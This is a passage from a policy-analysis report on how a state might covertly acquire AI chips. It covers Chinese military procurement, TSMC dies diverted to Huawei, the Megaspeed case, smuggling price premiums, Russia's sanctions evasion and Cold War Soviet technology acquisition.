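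Better counting would probably not close the gap, because most of these buyers sought small quantities. In January 2024, a military cyber unit in Beijing sought four servers with A100s for work that included password cracking. Bresnick (2026) notes in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that many PLA requests involve small sums and short deadlines, which suggests that the military is trying out many applications cheaply. Even the largest contract in WireScreen's study was small compared with the commercial trade. In that contract, the National University of Defense Technology awarded about $55 million for a cluster of 474 servers, or $116,000 per server. Eight H100s alone would cost about $200,000 at $25,000 each, so the servers probably held fewer or weaker chips. Even with eight H100s per server, the cluster would equal only 0.6 percent of the 660,000 H100e that Epoch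 estimates smugglers had moved by the end of 2025.

The military can also use computing power without buying chips. Its logistics force signed a 20 million yuan agreement to rent processor time from Paratera, a commercial company, so the hardware stays in that company's data center. Bresnick adds that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which trains on American chips, appear repeatedly in PLA procurement documents. In that case a private company needs the large cluster, and the military benefits without ordering chips itself.

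Nvidia offers another explanation. A spokesperson told The Wire China that the PLA does not depend on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" because China has "millions to spare" of its own chips. Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying this, and the repeated requests for its products show that domestic chips did not satisfy every PLA unit. But the military has also awarded contracts to suppliers of Huawei hardware, which would reduce its demand for smuggled chips.

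None of this reveals much about secret programs. A public tender invites strangers to bid, so it is a poor way to equip a project that officials want to hide. They could instead choose a supplier privately and pay from an unpublished budget. An observer would therefore see no large tenders whether China had a well-hidden secret program or none at all.

### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

The biggest known covert acquisition of AI hardware involved dies, the pieces of silicon that do a processor's calculations. It does not appear in smuggling totals because it did not involve finished Nvidia chips. Huawei has been unable to buy advanced chips from TSMC since the United States tightened its restrictions on Huawei in 2020. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B processor and found a die that TSMC had made.

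According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, TSMC had produced "nearly three million" of these dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that ordered them as its own products and diverted them to Huawei. Government officials gave CSIS a lower figure, saying that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies and that Huawei had all of them. The two accounts are compatible because the first figure is for dies TSMC made for Sophgo and the second is a minimum for what Huawei received. The CSIS figure is safer because it comes directly from officials and covers delivery, but those officials are anonymous and no court has tested either number. Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* reported that Sophgo denied ever having a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei.

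Each Ascend 910C, Huawei's stronger processor, uses two dies, so 2 million dies would be enough for 1 million processors. CSIS reports that about 75 percent of the processors survive assembly, which would leave 750,000. DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C delivers about 60 percent of an H100's performance when running trained models. On that basis, the dies could supply the equivalent of about 450,000 H100s, and 3 million dies would supply about 675,000. These figures are not strictly comparable with Epoch's H100e, and Huawei would also need enough memory for the dies. Still, Huawei may have obtained through one channel roughly as much capacity as all the known and estimated chip smuggling supplied through 2025.

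This case is hard to place on the scale. Sophgo appears to have been a private company with real products, including chips for video analysis. The head of Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines, is said to have co-founded it, according to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*. The outlet thought any involvement with Huawei would be surprising, because Bitmain itself depended on TSMC and had a lot to lose. No public evidence shows that the government paid for the dies or ordered Huawei to get them. But Huawei coordinates secret work for the state, so its commercial interests and Beijing's plans can be hard to separate.

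The case may be better evidence of past opportunities than of present ones. TSMC treated Sophgo as an ordinary customer and now faces a possible $1 billion penalty. A January 2025 rule imposed much stricter checks on who may order advanced chips, and CSIS expected the rule to make a repeat on this scale very unlikely.

Huawei's use of the dies also helped to expose them, because it put them into a commercial processor that analysts could take apart. If a government kept every processor inside a closed facility, outsiders could not do this.

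### A lithography program under state direction

The clearest case of state direction involves chipmaking machines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest circuits on silicon, and ASML says it has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a secret project in Shenzhen to build one. It relies mainly on two anonymous sources with knowledge of the project, and Chinese authorities did not respond to Reuters' questions.

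If they are right, the government does far more than tolerate or finance the project. It runs the project and has classified it, and Huawei coordinates a network of companies and research institutes with thousands of engineers. The team includes former ASML engineers, who received identity cards under false names. The project takes components from older ASML machines and buys other parts second-hand, sometimes through intermediary companies that hide the final buyer. It has also obtained export-restricted components made by Nikon and Canon.

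The team finished a prototype in early 2025, and Reuters first reported it that December. The machine generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The Chinese state is therefore willing to organize covert procurement in this industry when it considers the goal important enough. That makes a similar effort for AI chips plausible, although no public evidence shows that one exists. The project is weak evidence of how many chips such an effort could obtain, because a prototype needs small numbers of many different parts, while a large AI program needs tens of thousands of nearly identical chips. Even with state backing, the team struggled to obtain optical systems like those of the German firm Zeiss, which is largely why the prototype lags behind ASML's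 machines. AI chips are easier to find because manufacturers sell them to thousands of customers.

### Who stood behind Megaspeed

Megaspeed matters more than any other unresolved case because of its size. C4ADS puts Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware through 2025 at $4.6 billion, and the chips missing from the company's sites make up about two-fifths of the known total on Epoch's list. If Megaspeed was a state buyer, commercial buyers account for a much smaller share of the record than they appear to.

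Alice Huang founded the company in 2023. It came out of 7Road Holdings, a large Chinese video game company. According to The Business Times' *Alleged Chinese spy at centre of Nvidia firestorm is in Beijing* (2026), 7Road sold its Singapore subsidiary to Huang Le Ltd, a British Virgin Islands entity, and Huang took control. C4ADS describes a network of owners who may have ties to China, but it does not establish that any of them acted for the state.

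Culper Research, a short seller that profits if Nvidia's shares fall, alleges instead that the Chinese technology company Alibaba secretly financed Megaspeed, according to Benzinga's *Tip of the Iceberg*. If so, Megaspeed would be a front for a commercial buyer, and we could learn much less about the state from the case.

The *New York Times* alleges closer government involvement. According to its account, as relayed by ChinaTechNews.com's *Beyond Nvidia* (2026), Huang worked for the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The ministry reportedly told her to learn about Nvidia's hardware and build a relationship with its chief executive, Jensen Huang, that could help Beijing get restricted chips. Beijing denies that she was a spy. The Jerusalem Post's *US investigates Nvidia partner Megaspeed over China spy suspicions* reports that Reuters could not verify the allegations,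 and that Reuters' sources said American agencies were still trying to determine her relationship with the ministry. The evidence so far suggested to them that she probably shared information but was not a trained intelligence officer.

Even if that is correct, it does not settle Megaspeed's place on the scale, because a person can pass information to an intelligence service while running a company for private profit. To show state finance, investigators would have to trace the money behind the $4.6 billion to a government body. To show state direction, they would need evidence that officials decided what the company bought or where its servers went.

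Investigators have not publicly made a claim that strong. The US Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Singapore police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offenses related to suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role. Investigations into the company and six other people continue. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that Huang left in August 2025.

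### Beijing's brake on foreign chips

Beijing lets smuggled Nvidia chips circulate in China but holds back chips that Washington has agreed to license, which a government that simply wanted as many Nvidia chips as possible would not do. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* that Beijing seems to favor domestic chips even if that means shortages in the near term. Beijing may also fear that the United States would cut off supplies in a crisis.

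Chinese developers still need better chips than domestic factories can supply in quantity. Bresnick describes the resulting policy as a dual-track approach. Beijing told data center operators to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, while considering allowing H200s for advanced AI research. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in July 2026 officials told leading AI companies they could apply to buy a limited number of H200s if they explained why they needed them. The total might stay below 200,000. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw this as temporary help with training models, not a retreat from self-sufficiency.

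*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) cites two people who told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. In H100e, this stock would almost match Epoch's estimate for all smuggling through 2025. But the figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $25,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $15 billion, and Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in licensed Hopper sales to China for its third quarter, after very few deliveries earlier in the year. Nvidia may not yet have counted many of the chips as sold, or the anonymous estimate may be too high.

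There is better evidence that companies wanted more chips than Beijing allowed. The price of an H200 server in mainland China roughly tripled in the year to October 2026, and small quantities of chips arrived through intermediaries. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card that they could buy lawfully.

### Volumes if the state wanted the chips

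The easiest way for Beijing to obtain more chips would have been to approve more lawful imports. That option narrowed when Nvidia's then acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said on November 17, 2026 that the company would stop selling H200s in China (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Chips already in Hong Kong might still be available.

Lawful imports could replace some of the smuggled chips. CSIS cites reporting that Chinese companies had almost no demand for large-scale smuggling while they could lawfully buy A800s and H800s. If Beijing let more H200s in, some companies would probably stop buying them in the grey market, and smuggling could fall even as China's total supply rose. Beijing's current restrictions may therefore encourage some smuggling, while its preference for domestic chips discourages some, and nobody has measured which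 effect is larger.

Lawful imports would be of little use to a covert program because they leave export records. A government could instead use chips that private traders had already smuggled into the country, without smuggling any itself. In China, the relevant stock would be Epoch's 660,000 H100e, minus any chips that had broken or never arrived, and the companies that hold these chips are subject to Chinese law.

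This would transfer existing capacity, so Chinese AI companies would lose what the program gained. Outside analysts might also notice the losses. A developer that suddenly gave up tens of thousands of chips would have to delay models, rent more computing power abroad or limit its services, and analysts follow all three. A government could reduce the risk of being noticed by taking a small share from many companies, but it would then have to collect different kinds of chips from scattered sites and make them work together.

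## What a buyer willing to pay far above the market price can obtain

A government that does not want to take chips from its own companies has to get more of them from abroad, and its most obvious advantage over a private smuggler is money. A smuggler stops when the next deal would no longer be profitable, but a state could keep buying at two or three times the usual price if it thought the program important enough. How many more chips this would bring depends on whether low prices had been limiting smuggling.

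### What the markup pays for

The price premium is what a buyer of smuggled chips pays above the manufacturer's price. The best-developed theory of such premiums comes from research on illegal drugs. In "Risks and Prices" (1986), Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman argued that drug dealers pass the costs of law enforcement on to their customers. Some of these costs are ordinary business losses, such as seized goods. Others are the extra pay dealers expect for risking prison, just as deep-sea divers earn more than construction workers who do similar work on land.

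*How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) breaks down the cost of cocaine sold in the United States in 1990. Compensation for the risk of prison made up 24 percent, and compensation for the risk of violence another 33 percent. The drug's wholesale price in Colombia made up 1 percent. A courier would carry a kilogram of a legal product from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, while a kilogram of cocaine gained about $13,500 in value on the same trip.

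Seizures raise the cost of each chip that arrives. If a third of the chips are seized, a smuggler must buy 1.5 for every one delivered. At a purchase price of $31,000, each delivered chip would cost $46,500 before anyone was paid for taking risks. In general, a smuggler who loses a share s of the goods has to divide the cost of each unit by 1 − s. In a Florida case, prosecutors say that 400 A100s reached China, but that law enforcement stopped two further attempts involving ten supercomputers and 50 H200s (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). The premium may also have to cover bribes and interest on money tied up while the goods travel.

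In their 2023 forecast, Grunewald and Aird estimated how much smugglers would have to add to the price of a chip to break even, before any profit. For a network of small shell companies, they put the extra cost at $4,700 per chip, or 14 percent of the $35,000 they assumed for an H100. For a few real cloud companies that order in bulk, it was only $580, or 1.6 percent, because wages and office rents are spread over many more chips. Shipping came to about 20 cents per chip. These estimates are very uncertain (the range for shell companies runs from $93 to $410,000) and rest mostly on intuitions about staffing and salaries.

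Known markups are much larger. In one deal on Epoch AI's list, servers worth $180 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $230 million, a premium of 28 percent, or about $10,000 per chip. In another, servers worth $50 million sold for $103 million, a premium of 106 percent, or about $26,500 per chip. The final prices were closer together, at about $48,000 and $51,500 per chip, and a third broker's order came to $50,000 per chip. Three deals are not many, but they suggest that Chinese buyers faced roughly the same market price, and that the premium varied mainly because the manufacturers' prices did.

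Markups may exceed the estimated costs because they compensate people for risk. In that case, a state buyer that offers more should persuade more people to take the risk. But if brokers are charging what desperate customers will pay, a higher price would mostly make the same brokers richer.

The drug research gives some reason to doubt that price tracks risk closely. Cocaine cost a quarter as much in 2005 as in 1985, yet Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that an American seller's risk of prison had risen more than fivefold. Pollack and Reuter (2014) concluded in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* that prohibition raises prices far above those of a legal market, but they found little evidence that stricter enforcement raises them further.

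### The price of a B300 server in 2026

Chip prices in China rose in 2026 far above those in the earlier deals, which gives a rough test of what a buyer can get by paying high prices. Nvidia's partners sell the B300, a Blackwell chip, in servers of eight. Each server costs about $550,000 at the factory, according to *倒卖B300*, an investigation by the Chinese business magazine 财经杂志, but traders in Shenzhen asked for much more.

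| Date in 2026 | Asking price per server | Multiple of factory price |
|---|---|---|
| April | $0.8 million to $1.0 million | 1.5 to 1.9 |
| September | over $2.2 million | over 4 |
| October 10 | over $2.5 million | over 4.6 |
| Late November | $3.0 million to $3.4 million | 5.5 to 6.2 |

The first three rows convert the magazine's figures at 6.7 yuan to the dollar. The November prices come from HardverFokusz.hu's *Hatszoros áron árulják az Nvidia chipjeit Kínában* (2026). James (2026) reported in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that servers with older A100 chips had also tripled in price by June, to as much as $82,000, after a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze. If those servers held eight chips, a five-year-old A100 was selling for about what Grunewald and Aird gave as its normal price in 2023.

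Reports differ on how easy it was to find a B300 at these prices. In late November, Ferreira (2026) wrote in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* that a buyer in Shenzhen only had to ask the right person. A week later, 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, relayed a *South China Morning Post* account in which resellers said that B300 servers had sold out at $3 million and that customers who needed something immediately had to settle for H200s, H100s or even A100s.

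The hourly rent for a B300 in the United States fell from $7.72 in October to $7.19 in late November, while rents in China rose by almost 10 percent from the middle of November, so a worldwide shortage does not explain the price gap of more than $2 million per server. The constraint was probably getting chips into China, and even a gap that large did not quickly remove it.

Caulkins and Reuter distinguish two kinds of disrupted market. When oil reached $147 a barrel in July 2008, American drivers could still buy gasoline if they paid enough, but during the 1973 embargo some gas stations had none to sell at any price. If the resellers were telling the truth, the B300 market in early December resembled the 1973 gasoline shortage, at least for a while. Such shortages are rare and usually temporary. New smuggling routes take months to set up, so we do not yet know whether the prices of late 2026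 will attract more supply in 2027.

### From price to quantity

Economists describe how sellers respond to price with the supply elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity offered rises when the price rises by one percent. If the elasticity is the same at every price, the quantity is

Q = Q0 × (P/P0)^e

where Q0 is the quantity that sellers offer at the old price P0, P is the new price and e is the elasticity. The results vary a great deal with e.

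| Elasticity (e) | Quantity if the price doubles | Quantity if the price triples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 3 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 9 times |

Nobody has measured e for smuggled AI chips. Measuring it would require a period when demand changed but the difficulty of smuggling stayed the same. That rules out 2026, when the rules, enforcement and Chinese customs policy all changed. The H20 ban of 2025, when demand for smuggled chips jumped, comes closer. Calculating an elasticity from the surge in sales would also require a consistent series of prices from before and during the ban, which the known cases do not provide.

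The elasticity also depends on how long the buyer can wait. Within a week, dealers can sell only what they already have, but within a year they can recruit new partners and place new orders. A government that plans several years ahead should therefore get more for its money than one in a hurry. At very large quantities, the formula probably overestimates how much the buyer can get, because smugglers use the easiest routes first.

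The formula gives the total supply, which a state would have to share with other customers. Suppose smugglers bring in 280,000 chips a year, Epoch's median estimate for 2025, and a state doubles the market price. With an elasticity of 0.5, supply rises to 396,000 chips. If the higher price also makes private customers cut their purchases in half, to 140,000, the state gets the remaining 256,000. If the original price was $31,000, the state pays $62,000 per chip, or about $16 billion in total. Only 116,000 of its chips are additional for the country, because the other 140,000 would have gone to Chinese companies anyway. In this invented example, the covert program gets a large cluster, but the country pays about $138,000 for each chip it would not otherwise have had.

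### The cost of 100,000 chips

A covert program that wanted 100,000 chips would spend $3.1 billion at the Supermicro average of about $31,250 per chip, which includes a share of the server, or $9.4 billion at triple that price. If the mix of models were the same as in the Supermicro case, the chips would supply about 176,000 H100e.

Governments spend such amounts on programs they consider vital. The US CHIPS and Science Act set aside $39 billion to expand domestic chip production. Russia imported $8.8 billion of goods for military production in the first ten months of 2023, according to a US Senate report that Gerut cites. China has a much larger economy than Russia, so $9.4 billion spread over a few years would probably not strain its budget.

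Paying three times the price of the Supermicro servers may not be enough, though. At the $3 million that Shenzhen traders asked for a B300 server in late 2026, 100,000 chips would cost $37.5 billion, almost as much as the American production subsidies. China could still pay this, but the spending would be much harder to hide in a budget, and many smaller countries could not afford it. The program would also need buildings and electricity.

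### Russia's imports since 2022

Russia has shown how much a government can buy when it urgently needs controlled goods and will pay extra for them. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a coalition led by the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan restricted exports of 50 types of goods that Russia needs for its weapons. These goods, known as the "common high priority" list, include processors, radio equipment, bearings and machine tools.

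*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), a study from the KSE Institute in Kyiv, found that Russia's imports of these goods fell by more than half in value and did not return to their prewar level, even though the war had increased its need for them. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022, so the study relies on other countries' export data. China now supplies about three-quarters of these imports, up from 25 to 30 percent before the war.

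By 2025, Russia was paying a premium of about 300 percent for the Chinese goods, or four times what China's other customers paid for goods in the same categories. Across all its suppliers, however, Russia paid less than 50 percent above the world price for most of the war. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that such results depend heavily on how researchers combine different products and treat extreme values. Machine tools and their components were the only group on the list whose imports grew, and the premium on Chinese goods in that group was also close to 300 percent.

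Korhonen and Simola (2025), economists at the Bank of Finland, also found in *From sanctions to price surges* that sanctioned goods became more expensive even when they came from countries that had not joined the sanctions. Ma (2025) reports in *Despite their ‘no limits’ friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup* that the median price of such goods from China rose by 87 percent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for those from other countries.

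China's exports of ball bearings to Russia grew by 76 percent in value but fell by 13 percent in quantity, so the unit price doubled. The supply formula gives an elasticity of −0.2 for these figures, which would mean that higher prices made sellers offer less. More likely, sales to Russia became riskier or competition among its suppliers weakened, so Russia paid more for fewer bearings. An analyst who looks only at the prices and quantities of chips in a sanctioned market can likewise mistake such changes for sellers' response to price.

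Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions*, found that Russia did better. By 2023, suppliers in non-sanctioning countries had fully made up for the lost imports in 73 percent of the product categories they call strategic. Those categories come from an earlier version of the same list. Emlinger and Lefebvre counted categories, whereas Risinger and Hilgenstock added up dollars, so a few expensive goods that nobody replaced could account for much of the disagreement. The two studies also use different data and cover different years.

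Both agree that Russia paid more for many goods. Emlinger and Lefebvre attribute the general rise in import prices mainly to exporters raising their profit margins. Transport and insurance added only about 3 percent on average, but 53 percent for strategic goods from non-sanctioning countries. If this explanation is right, much of the extra money Russia paid became profit for its existing suppliers. Simola's (2026) review of this research in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* cites surveys in which Russian companies said that replacements from non-sanctioning countries, especially China, were often of lower quality.

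The products closest to AI chips are processors and other integrated circuits. Hong Kong, rather than Chinese suppliers, replaced Western suppliers of these products, though Risinger and Hilgenstock suspect that many of the chips are still Western products shipped by a longer route. Simola shows that the value of Russia's trade in processors and controllers was still lower in 2024 than in 2021. The customs figures combine all Russian buyers, so they cannot be used to determine whether an intelligence service obtained chips more easily than an ordinary importer.

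### Missile parts and AI servers

Russia has kept making weapons with imported parts. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency counted 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72 percent of them American. But most of the chips in these weapons are far easier to get than AI accelerators. Manufacturers sell nearly a trillion chips a year, and the great majority are cheap parts for cars, household electronics and medical devices. A dealer who orders a few thousand of them looks like any other customer. Quadrupling the price of a chip that costs a few dollars hardly changes the cost of a cruise missile.

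Few companies have a good reason to order hundreds of AI servers, each of which costs as much as a house. Russia could turn to Chinese factories for many of the goods that Western companies stopped selling, but China has no comparable second supplier of AI chips, only its own limited production. A missile needs just a handful of working parts, while an AI cluster needs thousands of matching servers and people to keep them running. Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems.

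In some ways, a covert buyer of AI chips has an easier task than Russia does in buying missile components. Russia needs new components for every missile it fires, while a covert AI program could buy its chips once and use them for years. At eight chips per server, 100,000 chips fill only 12,500 servers. The profit on each server is also far larger than the profit on a microcontroller, so a trader has reason to take large risks for a single order. Shenzhen dealers already sell to customers from heavily sanctioned countries. One told reporters that his clients included private buyers from Russia and Iran, according to HardverFokusz.hu.

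Judging from Russia's experience, a determined government could probably get some AI chips at a high price. That experience doesn't provide a useful numerical estimate, because the goods and sellers involved differ too much from those in the AI chip market.

### Where more money stops helping

Smugglers have to divert chips that Nvidia has already agreed to sell to someone. A higher price in Shenzhen does not lead TSMC to make more chips for them, because its capacity is limited in the short run and Nvidia decides which customers get the output. Epoch AI estimates that all the chips smuggled through 2025 amount to only about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, so there are enough chips to divert more, but the difficulty is finding a customer the seller will accept.

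Extra money does little to get a buyer past a seller's compliance checks. Gerut reports from court records that three people allegedly tried in October 2023 to buy 750 servers for $170 million using sham customers in Thailand. A company's compliance checks stopped the deal. The group then tried to order 500 more servers and failed again. A bid of twice the list price would probably have made the seller more suspicious. Grunewald and Aird expected vetting to be the biggest obstacle for bulk orders placed directly with manufacturers, which allow the largest volumes but face the strictest checks. A state could offer more money to people inside the supply chain, but each of them could report the offer.

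High prices attract swindlers as well as smugglers. 财经杂志 followed a broker who flew to Shenzhen in August 2026 after hearing a rumor that someone there had 1,000 B300 servers in stock. He found 40 or 50 other middlemen asking around at a hotel where an owner of some servers was supposed to be staying. Later he found a seller who claimed to have one server but would sell it only if the buyer also committed to about eight more for later delivery. Some of his prospective customers sent forged bank records. After two months, he had not completed a deal.

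A government can test servers before it pays and punish people at home who cheat it, but both take time and let more people learn about the purchase. Counting sellers, such as the crowd at the hotel, can also lead analysts to overestimate smuggling, because dozens of brokers may be offering the same few servers, or servers that do not exist.

An unusually high price can reveal a secret buyer. Newspapers now report B300 server prices in Shenzhen within days. An order for 100,000 chips would add more than a third to a market of 280,000 a year, and brokers who heard of a customer paying triple the usual price would tell their suppliers and raise their prices for everyone else. In 2026, such a buyer might have gone unnoticed because new rules and customs delays were already pushing prices up. Without those pressures, analysts would look for another explanation for the increase. A state could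 avoid this attention by buying slowly at ordinary prices, but then its larger budget would give it little advantage over a trader.

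## Intelligence services as buyers of computers and chips in the Soviet Union and East Germany

If money cannot get a government past sellers' compliance checks, it might turn to its intelligence services, which can recruit people inside foreign companies, keep officers abroad for years and protect smugglers from prosecution at home. In the 1970s and 1980s, the Soviet Union and East Germany ordered their services to obtain computers and chips that Western governments refused to sell them. Their efforts are the closest well-documented precedents for a state secretly buying AI chips.

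### The CoCom embargo

Western governments coordinated the embargo through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which they founded in Paris in November 1949. By 1985 its members were Japan and 14 NATO countries. They agreed on a list of products and technical data that none of them would sell to communist countries without a special exception, and each government enforced the list at home, some more strictly than others. Zatlin's *Out of Sight* (2008), a history based on East German secret police files, notes that West Germany never enforced the rules as thoroughly as the United States wanted, partly for the sake of its relations with East Germany.

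In 1974 President Nixon approved guidelines that allowed sales of moderately more powerful computers to communist countries. Gus Weiss, a White House official who had led the study behind the guidelines, writes in *Duping the Soviets* that they still prohibited sales of the largest machines, which were useful for nuclear weapons calculations and cryptography. Western companies could buy these machines freely, as they can AI chips today, so anyone who wanted to divert them had a large lawful market to buy from.

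### How the VPK ordered Western technology

*Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985) is the fullest public description of the Soviet system. The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, its Russian initials) was at the center of that system. Its members included the ministers for aviation, electronics, shipbuilding and the other main defense industries.

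When a Soviet design bureau wanted a Western document or machine, its ministry sent the VPK a request. If the commission approved, it set aside money for the purchase and assigned the request to one or more agencies. These included the KGB (civilian intelligence), the GRU (military intelligence), the foreign trade ministry and several scientific bodies. The KGB and GRU could pass requests on to the services of East Germany, Poland and other allies. The VPK reserved about 500 million rubles a year for these purchases, roughly $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power. Each ministry later reported what it had received and how much it had saved.

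Espionage was often a fallback. According to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), the State Committee for Science and Technology turned to the intelligence services when it could not get a technology openly or legally.

In one successful case from the early 1980s, the electronics ministry wanted an American machine for testing memory chips, and the VPK assigned the foreign trade ministry and the KGB to get one. They did, and Soviet engineers copied its design, which saved several hundred person-years of work.

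The VPK issued more than 3,500 requests a year in the early 1980s, and the agencies fully or partly filled about a third of them. Between 1976 and 1980 the agencies completely filled more than 3,500 requests. They collected more than 400,000 documents and 30,000 pieces of hardware, or fewer than nine pieces for each completed request. Only about 700 items a year were embargoed products with both civilian and military uses, such as equipment for making and testing chips. About 90 percent of the documents were unclassified.

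The Soviet and East European intelligence services filled 60 to 70 percent of the completed requests. They made about 90 percent of the small group of acquisitions that Soviet officials considered most significant for military research. The foreign trade ministry helped fill about 15 percent of all completed requests and concentrated on chip-making and communications equipment. Spies were therefore most useful when a single document or device was valuable enough to justify the effort.

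### Hired traders and bulk supply

The Soviet Union ran a separate program for goods it needed in quantity. The foreign trade ministry administered the program, but intelligence officers largely staffed the responsible office. Soviet industries wanted machines they could install directly in their factories, and sometimes complete production lines. In one year in the early 1970s, they illegally acquired 30 machines for growing silicon crystals, 99 furnaces for treating silicon wafers and 10 machines for aligning circuit patterns.

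| | VPK program | Trade diversion program |
|---|---|---|
| Main goods | Documents, samples and test equipment | Factory machines and finished circuits |
| Main purpose | Copying | Direct use in production |
| Main suppliers | KGB, GRU and allied services | Private traders |
| Reported volume | 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware a year, of all kinds | More than 2,500 major chip-making machines in about ten years, and perhaps as many as 100 million circuits a year |

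The Office of the Secretary of Defense gives percentages for the VPK but not for the trade program. It attributes most of the trade program's illegal purchases to private traders, who assisted with deals or carried them out on their own. It had identified more than 300 participating companies in over 30 countries. Some traders worked for a fixed fee and others for a percentage of the purchase price. They found the goods, organized the purchase and delivery, and sometimes set up the machines. Soviet officials usually agreed the terms in Moscow or another place that Western police could not reach, and then avoided direct involvement.

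The best-known trader was Richard Mueller, a West German who at one time had more than 75 companies in six Western countries. Between 1978 and 1983, he delivered computers and chip-making equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars to the Soviet Union. In late 1983 he tried to send seven large VAX computers from the American company Digital Equipment Corporation, but Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment.

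The Soviet Union thus relied on profit-seeking private traders for bulk supply despite its very large intelligence service, as buyers of smuggled AI chips do now. The KGB kept nearly 300 science and technology specialists abroad, and some 1,500 GRU officers collected technical information alongside their other duties. These officers could tell traders what to look for, assure them of payment and offer them a safe place to negotiate, but they apparently could not replace the traders, who knew the products and had ordinary business reasons to buy them.

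A government running a covert AI program would therefore not necessarily have a separate source of chips. It might compete with private customers for the same brokers, whose usual mistakes could expose its purchases. The Office of the Secretary of Defense suggested that stricter law enforcement and trade controls might do more than counterintelligence to stop the hired traders, because Soviet officials played such a small visible part in their deals.

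### The Farewell documents

Much of what Western governments knew about Soviet collection came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence had code-named Farewell. President Mitterrand of France told President Reagan about him in July 1981. Vetrov evaluated material for Directorate T, the KGB's department for science and technology, and he had photographed some 4,000 documents. According to Weiss, the documents named more than 200 officers of Line X, the directorate's operating arm, and provided over 100 leads to people these officers had recruited in the West. They also showed which goods Soviet industries had requested but not yet received.

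In January 1982, Weiss proposed that the United States supply some of those goods itself, with hidden faults, so that they would seem genuine on arrival but fail later. He reasoned that the plan could succeed even if the KGB discovered it, because Soviet industries would then distrust everything else Line X had collected. William Casey, the director of the CIA, liked the idea. Weiss writes that altered chips got into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines into a gas pipeline, and defective plans into chemical plants and a tractor factory. The United States also warned its allies, who expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources, and Line X's work in Europe collapsed.

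Weiss had proposed the operation, so his account of its success is hardly neutral. Later retellings do not always add independent evidence. Oleson (2024), for example, relies on Weiss for the origins of Directorate T. Still, the operation illustrates a risk of gathering a state's orders in one place. The VPK's lists enabled Western services to choose which Soviet projects to sabotage, whereas a private smuggler can usually betray only his own deals. A government that bought smuggled AI chips would have to consider whether another state had tampered with them.

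### Two counts of requests and two estimates of the gap

The figures for Soviet collection sometimes conflict. Weiss writes that Line X had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requirements, while the Office of the Secretary of Defense puts the share for all agencies at about a third a year. Both could be right, because unfilled requests stayed open. If the agencies filled a third of the remaining requests each year, they would have filled about 70 percent of any year's requests after three years (1 − (2/3)³). Weiss may also have counted only requests that the KGB had accepted.

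Estimates of the technological gap are harder to reconcile. The Office of the Secretary of Defense calculated that the Western lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to between four and six years in 1985, largely because of Western machines. Weiss cites Roald Sagdeev, a science adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, who later put the lag in computers and microelectronics at 15 years. The Pentagon's figure supported its case that allies should tighten their controls because smuggling was closing the gap, while Weiss used Sagdeev's to argue that controls and sabotage had kept it open. The two estimates may also measure different things, since a country can make decent chips without being able to build a leading computer.

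The American government was open about its purpose in publishing the 1985 paper. *Pentagon Sheds Light on How West's Technology Ends Up in Soviet Weapons*, a news report from the time, quotes the Pentagon official Richard Perle as saying at the paper's release that the Soviet effort was "vastly greater" than previously believed. The paper does not name the agency that wrote it, but it was probably the CIA. Robert Gates, then the CIA's head of analysis, hinted at this in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, telling the recipient that "you may find the graphics and style familiar."

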